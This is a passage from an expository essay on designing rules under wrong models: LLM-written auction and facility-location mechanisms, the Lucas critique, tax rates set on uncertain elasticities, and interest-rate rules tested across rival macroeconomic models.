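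### Mechanisms written as code

When software designs the mechanism, the designer can also estimate truthfulness from samples. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write rules, as short programs, for placing facilities such as clinics along a road. People report where they live and want a clinic nearby. A search procedure kept the programs with the lowest average distance to the nearest clinic, and heavily penalised any program if tests showed that people could gain more than a set tolerance by lying.

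The tests for five people and two clinics covered 1,000 random sets of locations, with ten false reports per person in each. The winning program showed no gain from lying in these tests. On a road of length 1, its average distance was 0.0524, compared with 0.0538 for the best competing method. Both averages give some people more weight than others.

The language model's description of the program mentioned only a mix of "clustering and optimization". Thach and colleagues read the code and found that the program splits people into a left half and a right half and places a clinic at the weighted median of each. In the tested setting, it always placed the clinics at the first and fourth person from the left, so nobody could gain by lying.

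With six people, somebody can gain by lying about where they live. Suppose they live at kilometres 0, 1, 10, 11, 12 and 13 of a 13-kilometre road, and the first three have a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1. If everyone is honest, the clinics go to kilometres 1 and 12, and the person at 10 is 2 kilometres from the nearest one. If she says she lives at 11.5, she is counted in the right half, where her weight moves the clinic to 11.5, only 1.5 kilometres from her home. More tests with five people and the same weights would never have found this. Anyone who can follow the program can look for such cases.

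Neural networks can also design mechanisms, but their workings are much harder to understand. RegretNet, the best-known example, uses one network to decide who gets what and another to set payments. Training rewards revenue and penalises "regret", the most that a participant could gain by lying, which is different from the designer's regret used elsewhere in robust design. Measuring a participant's regret requires a search for the best lie in each sampled case. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, warn that a weak search underestimates regret, so a network can appear truthful in training but fail against a stronger search or a different population. Researchers can prove limits on a trained network's regret, but only in restricted settings. Other networks, such as RochetNet, are truthful by construction but can represent only a narrower range of mechanisms.

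Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2025), in *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models*, combine readable code with a guarantee of truthfulness. In one of their applications, a language model writes the part of an auction that decides who wins, and fixed, human-written code then corrects it. The correction relies on a theorem by Roger Myerson. It shows that an auction can be truthful only if a winner who raises her bid still wins, and that the rule for who wins then determines what she must pay. Suppose the language model's code lets a bidder win with a bid between $10 and $20, lose between $20 and $30, and win again above $30. The correction lets her win only above $30 and charges her $30. A bidder who values the item at $15 now loses, and the item may go unsold, but nobody can gain by lying, whatever code the language model wrote. The search still estimates revenue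 by simulation, so errors in the simulated bidders can affect which of these truthful auctions it chooses.

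## The Lucas critique: when behaviour changes because the rule did

A simulator fitted to past data reproduces how people behaved under the old rules, but new rules can change that behaviour, as the firm's bonus changed the salesperson's. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas made this argument about the large economic models that governments then used to compare policies. He concluded that simulations with those models gave no useful information about the effects of a new policy, even if the models forecast well.

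The equations in such a model describe decisions, including how much households spend and firms invest. Most of these decisions depend on what people expect, including what they expect the government to do. When people learn that policy has changed, they revise their expectations and then their decisions, so the equations change too.

Lucas's point was that even a designer who knew the old equations exactly would go wrong, because different equations would hold after the rule changed. The error is therefore misspecification rather than sampling error.

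### A trade-off that disappears with use

Suppose past data fit this relation, in percentages:

unemployment = 6 − ½ × inflation

In those years inflation moved up and down around zero, and people expected it to be zero. A government that wants unemployment of 4 per cent therefore chooses inflation of 4 per cent. But unemployment really depends on how far inflation exceeds what people expect:

unemployment = 6 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

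At first people still expect zero, and unemployment falls to 4 per cent. Once they expect 4 per cent inflation, unemployment returns to 6 per cent and the inflation remains. If the government then fits its equation to newer data and tries again, the same thing happens:

| Inflation people expect | Relation in the data | Inflation that seems to give 4% unemployment | Unemployment once people expect that inflation |
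|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 − ½ × inflation | 4% | 6% |
| 4% | 8 − ½ × inflation | 8% | 6% |
| 8% | 10 − ½ × inflation | 12% | 6% |

Only the constant changes from row to row. Lucas noticed that forecasters routinely adjusted the constants in their equations when recent errors were all in the same direction. This kept their short-term forecasts accurate, so good forecasts were no evidence that a model could be used to compare policies.

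Adding past inflation to the equation does not help. Suppose each year's inflation used to be about half the previous year's, and people expected this. The data then fit

unemployment = 6 − ½ × inflation + ¼ × last year's inflation

With inflation held at 8 per cent, this equation gives unemployment of 4 per cent for ever. In reality people would come to expect 8 per cent inflation, and unemployment would go back to 6 per cent.

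The slope can change as well. In Lucas's own model of output, a supplier sees the price in one market and cannot tell whether a surprising rise reflects demand for the product or general inflation. If general inflation has accounted for half the variance of such surprises, the supplier treats half the rise as real and produces more. If erratic policy raises that proportion to three-quarters, the supplier treats only a quarter of the rise as real and responds half as strongly.

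The government's rule, to hold inflation at 4 per cent, has one adjustable number, and anyone can read it. But the model understates unemployment by half a point for each point of inflation, so the model gap grows as the government moves away from past policy. Searching for the lowest predicted unemployment therefore favours the rules with the largest gaps. Publishing the rule doesn't help either, because if people believe it, they expect 4 per cent inflation from the start and unemployment never falls.

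### One tax credit, several effects

Another of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by implicitly assuming that firms regarded every tax change as permanent. But a government that uses the credit to fight a slump wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy sooner.

Lucas assumed an interest rate of 14 per cent and equipment that wears out at 15 per cent a year. With no credit now or later, using a $100 machine for a year costs the firm $29, which is the $114 it pays, including interest, minus the $85 the machine is still worth. A permanent 10 per cent credit cuts the purchase price to $90, or $102.60 with interest. It also lowers the used machine's value to $76.50, because buyers can get new ones at a discount, so a year's use costs $26.10. If the credit ends after a year, the used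 machine is worth the full $85 and a year's use costs $17.60.

Expectations also matter while the credit is off, because a machine that a firm buys without the credit could lose value if the credit returns.

| What firms expect | Cost of a year's use, credit off | Credit on | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, but a permanent one if it ever comes | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Credit on for one year, then off for five on average | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
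| Credit on every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

In Lucas's model, the capital that firms want rises in proportion to the reduction in this cost. The credit is therefore about 4.5 times as powerful in the second case as in the first, and about 7 times as powerful in the third. Lucas thought the 4.5 figure would be somewhat lower if firms took longer to adjust. Here the conventional model understates the credit's effect, so a designer who trusted it might reject a useful policy.

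### The proposed remedies

One remedy is to estimate policy-invariant or "deep" parameters, which should not depend on policy. These mainly describe people's preferences and the technology available to firms. Lucas expected one of them, suppliers' willingness to shift production between periods, to be "reasonably stable". In the inflation example, the designer would estimate the equation that includes expected inflation and then work out what people would expect under each policy. The usual assumption is rational expectations, meaning people make no systematic forecasting errors.

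Lucas also recommended rules that people can anticipate. If a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn about the change slowly, and nobody can predict their response. If the government instead makes "fully discussed and understood changes in rules", economists have some hope of predicting the response. Lucas argued that nobody could use data to show that an official with discretion would do better than a rule, but he did not claim that rules produce better results.

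The supposedly deep parameters may also shift. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, explain that a model built on preferences can misdescribe what people want, what constrains them, or how they form expectations. A policy change can then move its estimated parameters just as it moves those of an older model. Hurtado, an economist at the Bank of Spain, found that the parameters of a standard model of this kind would have shifted markedly after the monetary expansion of the early 1970s, and that the model would have behaved much like the old inflation-unemployment equations.

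### How much estimated relations have moved

Keynesian economists, whose models Lucas was attacking, replied that the size of the problem had to be determined from evidence. *Reacting to the Lucas Critique*, by Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, describes how these economists rejected the critique as a general principle during the 1970s and 1980s. In a 1981 book with Thomas Sargent, Lucas later agreed that whether a particular model still holds after a policy change is an empirical question.

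Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, reviewed every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no evidence supporting the critique. They also illustrated how to refute it by testing British demand for money for "super exogeneity". In such a test, economists check whether the estimated relation stayed the same when variables such as interest rates began to behave differently.

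Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, applied this test to artificial data from an economy in which the critique mattered a great deal. The test could not detect this in samples of realistic size, so many of the apparent refutations of the critique may only reflect small samples.

Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked how much the relations should have changed. In the simulated economies, people were forward-looking, and the central bank changed its interest-rate rule by about as much as economists estimate that the US Federal Reserve did around 1980. People recognised each change at once and believed it was permanent. For each case, Rudebusch generated 5,000 histories with 120 quarters under each rule, fitted a model with no explicit expectations, and tested whether its equations had changed.

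A test of this kind reports a change 5 per cent of the time even when there is none. Across the forward-looking economies and policy changes, the median rate was 6 per cent and the highest was 15.8 per cent. The estimated equations did change, but not by much. When Rudebusch roughly doubled the sensitivity of output to interest rates, the highest rate rose to 45 per cent.

Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found that the usual tests miss real changes because they assume that the size of the unexplained movements in inflation and output stays constant. A change in policy can alter that size as well as the equations' coefficients. In 20,000 simulated histories, correcting for this raised the detection rate from 9 to 45 per cent for the inflation equation and from 3 to 17 per cent for the output equation, so even the corrected test usually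 missed the change.

Lubik and Surico also simulated a larger shift in policy than Rudebusch did. In their first period, the central bank raised interest rates by only 0.4 points for each extra point of inflation, too little to determine a single path for the economy. Rudebusch had excluded this case by adjusting the estimated rules to keep the simulated economy stable. When Lubik and Surico excluded it too, the correction raised the detection rate for inflation only from 10 to 23 per cent.

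With US data from 1960 to 2005, the usual test found no change in the inflation or output equation. The corrected tests found a break in the Federal Reserve's rule in 1980, in the inflation equation in 1981, and in the output equation in 1983. This order fits Lucas's argument, although other events could have changed the equations in those years. In Lubik and Surico's simulations, the change in policy made inflation both less volatile and less persistent, as happened in the United States. Smaller shocks to the economy, an alternative explanation, reduced only the volatility.

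Estrella and Fuhrer tested both kinds of model on US data from 1966 to 1997, looking for changes at the dates when the Federal Reserve was known to have changed its procedures or its chairman. For the model without explicit expectations, differences as large as those observed would arise by chance 19 to 66 per cent of the time, so they could not reject stability. For the simplest forward-looking model, the chance was below one in ten million. A version with persistent shocks did better, but the chances were still low enough to reject stability, at 0.15 to 4.9 per cent.

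This is awkward for the first remedy, but it counts against these particular models more than against the idea of estimating preferences. The simplest forward-looking model fitted the data badly to begin with, and it failed only because average inflation and output had shifted. Estrella and Fuhrer also rejected the older model's stability when they let the data choose the date of the break, which they found in the second quarter of 1983. Lubik and Surico later dated the break in their output equation to the same quarter.

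A more recent study supports Lucas. Karimova, Simsek and Orhan (2020), in *Policy implications of the Lucas Critique empirically tested*, applied the super exogeneity test to American demand for money from 1990 to 2015. They found that the estimated relation did not hold after the Federal Reserve began buying assets on a huge scale following the 2008 financial crisis.

These studies suggest that the older equations shifted only modestly when policy changed within its usual range, though the tests were too weak to rule out larger shifts. Rudebusch warns that a model that survived past changes may still be unsuitable for judging rules outside historical experience. This warning matters most to a designer who searches widely for the best rule, because the search is likely to include such rules.

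### What a readable rule contributes

Lucas's tax calculations assume a fixed, fairly simple rule that both firms and forecasters know. A designer who publishes such a rule and keeps to it knows which row of the tax table applies. But the credit is 10 per cent in every row, so firms need to know when it will start and stop as well as its terms. If the legislature renews a one-page credit unpredictably, firms can easily read it but still have to guess when it will apply.

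Even when people's expectations are correct, the designer has to know how they will act on them. A government that announces a 4 per cent inflation target may know exactly what people expect, but it will still make the wrong prediction unless it also knows that only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment. Publishing the rule removes uncertainty about expectations, but the designer must learn about behaviour in some other way.

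None of these tests compares simple rules with complicated ones. The interest-rate formulas in the simulations have only a few numbers, but they are economists' summaries of what the Federal Reserve did, not rules it had promised to follow. So the results cannot show that behaviour shifts less under a readable rule.

The Lucas critique supports staying close to policies that people have already experienced more than it supports keeping rules simple. If the government in the example keeps inflation between zero and 1 per cent, its model misstates unemployment by at most half a percentage point. A rule with many adjustable numbers could stay within that range, while the 4 per cent target falls outside it despite having only one.

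## Tax rates set on wrong estimates of how people respond

A flat income tax takes the same percentage of everyone's income, so the government has only one rate to choose. To raise as much revenue as possible, it has to predict how much income people will report at each rate. Higher rates lead people to work less, take more of their pay in untaxed forms, or hide income. Economists measure these responses together with the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep of each extra dollar rises by 1 per cent.

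### A flat tax with the wrong elasticity

Suppose people would report $100 billion if there were no tax, and that reported income varies with the kept share, 1 − t, raised to the power e, where e is the elasticity. Revenue in billions of dollars is then

R(t) = 100 × t × (1 − t)^e

Its derivative is zero where 1 − t = e × t, so the rate that raises the most revenue is

t = 1/(1 + e)

*The Elasticity of Taxable Income with Respect to Marginal Tax Rates* (Saez, Slemrod and Giertz, 2009) contains the same formula. It gives a rate of 83 per cent if the elasticity e is 0.2 and 56 per cent if e is 0.8.

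| Tax rate | Revenue if e = 0.2 | Revenue if e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $27.9 billion | $22.6 billion |
| 56% | $47.2 billion | $29.0 billion |
| 83% | $58.2 billion | $19.9 billion |

A government that believes e is 0.2 sets the rate at 83 per cent and expects $58.2 billion. If e is really 0.8, it collects $19.9 billion. That is about two-thirds less than it forecast, and 32 per cent less than the $29.0 billion it could have raised with a 56 per cent rate.

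The government's model overstates revenue at every rate, by about $5 billion at 30 per cent and $38 billion at 83 per cent, so a government seeking more revenue again moves towards the rates where the model is most wrong. Considering only flat taxes doesn't help, because a flat tax can be set at any of these rates.

The forecast above assumes that the government knows what people would report with no tax. In practice, the government would start from what they report under the current tax. If the current rate is 30 per cent, the model is at least right about revenue at that rate, and revenue at 83 per cent falls short of the forecast by 58 per cent instead of two-thirds. That revenue is still 32 per cent below the best achievable.

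If the government makes the opposite mistake and believes e is 0.8 when it is 0.2, it sets the rate at 56 per cent and collects $47.2 billion, 19 per cent less than the most it could collect.

The proportional losses differ because reported income depends on the share of income people keep after tax. Raising the rate from 56 to 83 per cent increases it by half but cuts the kept share from 44 to 17 per cent, and with an elasticity of 0.8 reported income falls by 54 per cent. Lowering the rate from 83 to 56 per cent cuts it by a third, and reported income rises by 22 per cent. A rate close to 100 per cent can lose nearly all revenue, but a rate that is a third too low can lose at most a third, because income does not shrink when the rate falls.

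The mistaken 56 per cent rate loses the government slightly more revenue than the mistaken 83 per cent rate ($11.0 billion against $9.2 billion), so a government that cares only about dollars of revenue has no reason to keep rates low when in doubt. A better argument for caution is the effect on taxpayers, measured by their income after tax minus what it costs them to earn it. The 83 per cent rate leaves them about $11 billion worse off than the right rate would, on top of the government's loss, whereas the 56 per cent rate leaves them about $22 billion better off.

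### The top rate

Most income taxes charge a higher rate above some threshold. Emmanuel Saez set out a formula for the best top rate in 2001, and it needs only one more number than the flat-tax formula. Let K be the threshold, Z the average income of the people above it, and t the top rate. If the government raises t by a small amount d and nobody responds, it gains (Z − K) × d per person. But the average income falls by e × Z × d/(1 − t), and the government loses t times that amount. The gain and loss are equal when

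t = 1/(1 + a × e), where a = Z/(Z − K)

In the United States, the Pareto parameter a has been about 1.6 for thresholds above $300,000, so people who earn more than $300,000 earn about $800,000 on average. Because a is more than 1, the revenue-maximizing top rate is lower than the revenue-maximizing flat rate. Raising the top rate collects extra tax only on income above the threshold, but people respond as strongly as if the higher rate applied to everything they earn.

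With an elasticity of 0.5, the formula gives a top rate of 55.6 per cent. The elasticity also determines how much revenue a small increase in the top federal rate, then 35 per cent, would raise. At an elasticity of 0.5, the government loses 43 cents of each dollar it would otherwise gain, because people respond to the higher rate. The loss is 17 cents at 0.2 and 86 cents at 1. The formula gives the best top rate only if society puts no value on an extra dollar for the rich. Otherwise, it gives an upper limit.

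### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the modern evidence comes from the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which cut top rates sharply. Martin Feldstein compared how incomes changed between 1985 and 1988 in groups whose tax rates had changed by different amounts. He calculated the elasticity by dividing the difference in percentage income growth between groups by the difference in percentage growth of their kept share, the part of each extra dollar left after tax. His estimates ranged from 1 to 3, but the top group contained only 57 tax returns. Saez and colleagues report that the estimate fell from about 2 to about 0.6 when Gerald Auten and Robert Carroll applied the same method to a much larger Treasury sample.

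That part of the disagreement was sampling error, but the rest remained even with more tax returns. Using one method and one set of data, Wojciech Kopczuk got an elasticity of 2.3 with no income cutoff, 0.36 after leaving out people with incomes below $10,000, 0.82 with a cutoff of about $21,000, and almost zero with a cutoff of $30,000.

In the 2012 version of their review, Saez and colleagues put the best available estimates between 0.12 and 0.40. Other economists have gone higher. Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl (2020), in *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness*, report that Peter Diamond and Saez called 0.57 a conservative upper bound, while Seth Giertz found values from 0.78 to 1.46 over periods of three to six years. The formulas turn these differences into very different taxes:

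| Elasticity | Source | Flat rate that raises the most | Top rate that raises the most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Low end of the 2012 range | 89% | 84% |
| 0.40 | High end of the 2012 range | 71% | 61% |
| 0.57 | Diamond and Saez's upper bound | 64% | 52% |
| 1.46 | Giertz's highest estimate | 41% | 30% |
| 3 | Feldstein's highest estimate | 25% | 17% |

Official revenue forecasts are just as sensitive to assumptions about how people respond. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Tax Options*, raising US capital gains tax rates by five percentage points would have brought in $69 billion in 2025 if nobody changed their behaviour. It would have brought in around $20 billion under the response the report attributes to the Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates revenue for Congress.

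The estimates disagree partly because most studies follow taxpayers for between one and five years. Such a short period can make the response look too large, because people move income from one year to another. In 1986, for example, Americans rushed to sell assets before the top rate on capital gains rose from 20 to 28 per cent. It can also make the response look too small, because people take many years to change careers or build businesses. Saez and colleagues concluded in 2012 that there were no convincing estimates of the long-run elasticity, the figure a tax designer needs most.

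Another reason is income shifting. After 1986, many American businesses switched to a legal form whose profits appear on their owners' personal tax returns. Reported personal income rose, as if lower rates had encouraged people to earn more, but corporate income fell. Saez and colleagues show that, with an elasticity of 0.5, the top rate that raises the most revenue is 62.2 per cent instead of 55.6 if half of the income that disappears from personal returns is taxed elsewhere at 30 per cent. Kopczuk (2025), in *Shifting and other problems with taxable income elasticity*, calls shifting the biggest weakness of the empirical work and suggests measuring how total revenue responds, across all taxes and over time. Researchers rarely have data that link a person's tax returns to those of the businesses they own.

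High incomes have also been growing faster than others for reasons unrelated to tax. This trend can look like a response to a tax cut for the rich, or hide a response to a tax rise. Dufour, Michaud and Smart (2026), in *Salience and the Elasticity of Taxable Income*, try to avoid this problem by using differences in the size of top-rate changes and in the incomes at which they apply. They find that people with higher incomes respond more to changes in the top rate.

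Journals and researchers also select which results to publish. Neisser (2021), in *The Elasticity of Taxable Income*, analysed 1,720 estimates from 61 studies and found that they varied with the context and the researcher's choice of method, and that selective reporting was common. Signs of selective reporting were stronger in published articles than in working papers, according to a summary on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy. Elminejad, Havranek and colleagues (2024), in *Intertemporal Substitution in Labor Supply*, examined over 700 estimates of a related elasticity, which measures how people's work responds to temporary changes in pay. They found that publication bias had exaggerated the average estimate of 0.5.

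With so many estimates available, people can also choose one that suits them. The Cato Institute, a think tank that campaigns for lower taxes, accuses economists who favour redistribution of picking low elasticities to justify top rates of 73 to 83 per cent. An opponent of high taxes could just as easily pick a high elasticity. A rule that depends on a single estimate is easy to manipulate in this way.

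### Choosing the elasticity

Some of the disagreement between estimates may reflect real differences in how firms respond. In *The Elasticity of Corporate Taxable Income Across Countries*, Agostini, Asatryan and colleagues (2026) applied one method to company tax returns from sixteen countries. They estimated elasticities from 0.08 to 1.9, based on how many firms report profits right around zero, where tax begins. They link the differences partly to tax policy, and conclude that the same reform could affect revenue very differently from one country to another.

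Slemrod and Kopczuk (2000), in *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income*, argued that governments partly choose the elasticity through what they tax and how well they enforce it. In their main example, people divide their spending among many goods, and the government decides which of them to tax. When people are compensated for the tax, the elasticity equals the untaxed share of their spending. Extending the tax from 60 to 80 per cent of spending therefore halves the elasticity from 0.4 to 0.2. A broader tax costs more to administer, so the government weighs that cost against the benefit of a smaller response.

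The US evidence fits this idea. Jonathan Gruber and Saez estimated an elasticity of 0.12 for income before deductions, compared with 0.65 for the taxable income of people who itemised their deductions. Kopczuk's results implied that a person with no access to deductions would not respond to tax rates.

A government that treats the elasticity as fixed can therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a correct estimate. If loopholes make the elasticity 0.8, the flat-tax formula gives a rate of 56 per cent, but closing the loopholes might be a better policy. A government that considers only the rate will miss this option because its rule class doesn't include it.

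Closing loopholes also reduces the revenue lost when the government misjudges the elasticity. Suppose it halves both the estimated and the true elasticity in the flat-tax example, so that the government believes e is 0.1 when it is really 0.4. The mistake then costs 20 per cent of the best achievable revenue instead of 32. A tax with few exemptions is therefore one kind of simplicity that gives some protection, because it leaves people fewer ways to respond. The government still has to estimate the new elasticity, and the Lucas critique also applies here, because the government can't get that estimate from data on the old tax.

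### Designing for an uncertain elasticity

Economists usually handle doubt about an elasticity by calculating the best tax for one value and then checking how much that tax changes with other values. Lockwood and colleagues object that this doesn't tell a government what to do when the results differ. They propose listing the plausible elasticities, giving each a probability, and choosing the tax with the highest average social welfare.

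In the simplest example, half the population has a low income and half has a high income, and the government sets one tax rate and pays everyone the same grant. The elasticity is 0.1 with probability 0.7 and 1.1 with probability 0.3, an average of 0.4. A government that treats 0.4 as certain sets a rate of 42.9 per cent. A government that allows for both possibilities sets a rate of 47.2 per cent, or 45.2 per cent if its budget must balance under either elasticity.

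The flat tax from the start of this section shows why uncertainty can raise the best rate. Suppose the government thinks elasticities of 0.2 and 0.8 are equally likely. The average is 0.5, for which the best rate is 67 per cent, but the rate with the highest average revenue is 72 per cent. At high rates, a low elasticity leaves much more income to tax than a high one, so the low-elasticity case counts for more in the average. Lockwood and colleagues point out that the effect depends on the starting point. In their examples, the best rates are well above the current one. If current rates were already too high, a high elasticity would mean that a tax cut brought in more income, and the effect could reverse.

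To inform a realistic tax schedule, nine prominent public finance economists estimated the probabilities of various long-run elasticities. The average elasticity was 0.57, with a probability of about 12 per cent on values above 1. Compared with a schedule designed for exactly 0.57, the robust schedule raises marginal rates on incomes above $100,000 by about 7 percentage points and lowers average tax rates on lower incomes. The gain is 0.7 per cent of consumption, or $138 billion a year. If the budget must balance in every case, marginal rates rise by about 5 points instead and the gain falls to $37 billion. People are then worse off than under the schedule designed for 0.57 if the elasticity turns out to be very high.

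The robust schedule differs from the ordinary one but is hardly simpler. Both are U-shaped, with high marginal rates at the bottom and top and lower ones in between. In one simulation, the dips in rates just below $50,000 and $100,000 became shallower, because a government that is unsure how people will respond does not know exactly where their incomes will end up. In another, with a small chance of a very high elasticity, a steep rise in rates above $50,000 hid the smoothing. Lockwood and colleagues stress that they cover only a small part of what a government doesn't know. Their method also needs believable probabilities, and the views of nine economists are a weak basis for them.

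Vairo (2025), in *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation*, extends Carroll's theorem about pay to a government that knows only some of the ways workers can earn income and assigns no probabilities to the others. If all workers are alike, the tax with the best worst-case result is a single rate, perhaps with a fixed payment to everyone. If they differ, the best guarantee comes from marginal rates that never fall as income rises, and under some conditions the rates must strictly rise. Falling rates would encourage workers to gamble on very high incomes, which lowers average revenue, while rising rates let the government collect more from more productive workers. Carroll's simple rule therefore holds only when the government does not need to treat people differently. Vairo also cites work by Bhandari and co-authors in which a little uncertainty about how productivity is distributed makes the best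 tax less progressive, so robustness does not always favour progressive taxes.

### One number with more weight

A single rate does protect against some errors, as a single price did for the seller who was wrong about Friday's bidders. Suppose a government wants to maximise revenue from two equally large groups of taxpayers. Both have an elasticity of 0.8, but the government thinks one group's is 0.2. If it can set a separate rate for each group, it charges that group 83 per cent and loses 16 per cent of the maximum revenue from the two groups combined. If it must charge everyone the same rate, it chooses 72 per cent and loses only 10 per cent. But if it makes the same mistake about both groups, it charges everyone 83 per cent under either system and loses 32 per cent.

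Estimates of how people respond to taxes can be wrong in the same direction for many groups, because people retime or shift their income or because studies are published selectively. A flat tax has fewer places for such errors to enter, but an error in its single rate affects all the revenue.

The government can protect that number directly. The table shows what it keeps of the best achievable revenue under five ways of choosing a flat rate:

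| How the government chooses the rate | Rate | Kept if e = 0.2 | Kept if e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts an estimate of 0.2 | 83% | 100% | 68% |
| Trusts an estimate of 0.8 | 56% | 81% | 100% |
| Uses the average elasticity, 0.5 | 67% | 92% | 95% |
| Maximises the worst-case ratio | 69% | 93% | 93% |
| Maximises average revenue | 72% | 96% | 90% |

All five rules are equally simple, but the last three do much better when the government's preferred estimate is wrong. Allowing for uncertainty matters far more than which method the government uses to do it.

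A legal cap on the tax rate works even if the government is sure of its estimate. With a cap of 70 per cent, a government that wrongly believes the elasticity is 0.2 loses 8 per cent of the best achievable revenue instead of 32 per cent, because the cap rules out the rates at which its model is most mistaken. If the government's estimate is right, the cap costs it less than 6 per cent. The cap does not protect against setting the rate too low because the elasticity was overestimated. That would require a legal minimum rate.

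## Interest-rate rules tested across rival models of the economy

Economists disagree about how interest rates affect inflation and output, and they have built many rival models of the same economy. Researchers can use these models to test whether simple rules still work when the model used to design them is wrong. They find the best rule in one model, which stands in for the designer's simulator, and then run it in each of the others, which stand in for the real economy.

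### The Taylor rule

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate to keep inflation near a target and output near capacity, the level the economy can sustain without pushing inflation up. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds capacity. In 1993 John Taylor proposed a formula for the interest rate, which Taylor and Williams (2010), in *Simple and Robust Rules for Monetary Policy*, write as

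interest rate = r* + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap

Here r* is the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Taylor set both r* and the inflation target at 2 per cent. If inflation is 4 per cent and output is 1 per cent above capacity, the rate is 2 + 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 7.5 per cent. With inflation on target and output at capacity, it is 4 per cent. Each extra point of inflation raises the rate by 1.5 points, so borrowing becomes more expensive even after adjusting for inflation. In most models, raising the rate by less than the rise in inflation does not keep inflation stable.

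The rule came out of a Brookings Institution project that tested many rules in many models. No single rule was best, but the better ones responded to inflation and output, not to the exchange rate. A rule that responds to the exchange rate can be just as short, so the choice of variables mattered as well as their number.

The Taylor rule is easy to read, but it is not detail-free, because the central bank must supply r* and the economy's capacity, neither of which it can observe.

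### Moving rules between four models

*Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) uses four models of the US economy. They are the Fuhrer-Moore model, a small Federal Reserve research model called MSR, Taylor's multi-country model, and the model the Federal Reserve's staff used. People have rational expectations in all four, but the models otherwise differ a good deal. The Fuhrer-Moore model represents all spending with one equation, while the largest model has more than 100 equations. A burst of inflation fades slowly in the Fuhrer-Moore model and MSR, but disappears within about a year in Taylor's model.

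For each model, they looked for the rule with the lowest value of

λ × variance of the output gap + (1 − λ) × variance of inflation

where λ is the weight on steady output. They also capped how much the interest rate could move from quarter to quarter, at the volatility produced by a rule estimated from the Federal Reserve's behaviour between 1980 and 1996. More aggressive rules score better on paper, but they often call for negative interest rates. Levin and colleagues also doubted that their equations would hold under policies so unlike past ones, which is the Lucas critique again.

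Their simple rules have three adjustable numbers, ρ, α and β:

rate = ρ × last quarter's rate + (1 − ρ) × (r* + inflation) + α × (inflation − target) + β × output gap

Taylor's rule sets ρ at 0 and both α and β at 0.5, but in all four models the best ρ is close to 1. If ρ is exactly 1, the formula gives the *change* in the rate, and r* drops out. With this "first-difference" rule, the bank therefore has to choose only α and β and doesn't need to estimate r*.

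The table gives the standard deviation of the output gap and then of inflation, in percentage points, under three rules:

| Rule (α, β, ρ) | Fuhrer-Moore | MSR | Fed staff | Multi-country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's rule (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 2.68, 2.63 | 0.99, 0.70 | 2.92, 1.86 | 2.89, 2.58 |
| First-difference rule chosen in the Fed staff model (0.8, 1.0, 1) | 2.37, 2.45 | 0.58, 0.53 | 1.41, 1.65 | 1.95, 1.79 |
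| Best rule for a fifth model, by Rotemberg and Woodford (1.5, 0.06, 1.3) | 21.2, 7.13 | 1.95, 0.41 | 6.32, 1.55 | 4.31, 2.06 |

The first-difference rule performs better than Taylor's in every model on both measures. It also makes the interest rate more volatile, but first-difference rules keep their advantage when Levin and colleagues hold interest-rate volatility equal.

The rule in the last row also has three coefficients, but in the Fuhrer-Moore model it produces a standard deviation of output of 21 per cent. In two of the models it keeps inflation slightly steadier than the first-difference rule does, but makes output much more variable. Having few coefficients did not protect the rule when their values suited the wrong model.

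Levin and colleagues then tested how much rules with more numbers would improve results. In the Fuhrer-Moore model, an eight-number rule that responds to everything the bank can observe was almost indistinguishable from the best three-number rule. In MSR, a 12-number rule that treats consumption, investment, inventories and government spending separately brought gains they call "visible but not striking". Restricting the bank to simple rules therefore worsens results only slightly in these models.

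They took two first-difference rules from the Fed staff model and ran them in the other three models. Compared with the best three-number rule for each model, the loss was at most 3 per cent higher in MSR and 5 per cent higher in the multi-country model, but 16 and 29 per cent higher in Fuhrer-Moore. They also took complicated rules from MSR and ran them in the other models. These rules came fairly close to the best three-number rules in the Fuhrer-Moore and Fed staff models, but did much worse in the multi-country model.

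The paper's abstract puts this more strongly, stating that complicated rules "typically perform poorly in the other models". The evidence is one clear failure in three cases, and the body of the paper describes the complicated rules only as "somewhat less robust". The comparison is also uneven, because the simple rules came from the Fed staff model and the complicated ones from MSR.

Even the first-difference rule's success depends on an assumption shared by all four models, that spending responds to long-term interest rates, which reflect what people expect the central bank to do later. A small rise in the short-term rate therefore moves long-term rates a lot if people expect it to last. When Levin and colleagues made spending in the Fuhrer-Moore model depend on the short-term rate instead, the best ρ fell from 0.85–0.95 to 0.56–0.8.

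### Models that disagree more

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, chose three models that treat expectations differently. In the first, people look only ahead. In the second, built by Rudebusch and Svensson, inflation and output depend only on the past. The third combines the two approaches.

The next table shows how far each rule's loss exceeds that of the best possible policy in each model. Here the central bank gives equal weight to the variances of inflation and output and half that weight to the variance of interest-rate changes. Each rule has three numbers.

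| How the bank chooses the rule | ρ | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in the forward-looking model | 1.5 | 4% | 48% | unstable |
| Best in the mixed model | 0.9 | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Best in the backward-looking model | 0.1 | 50% | 32% | 1% |
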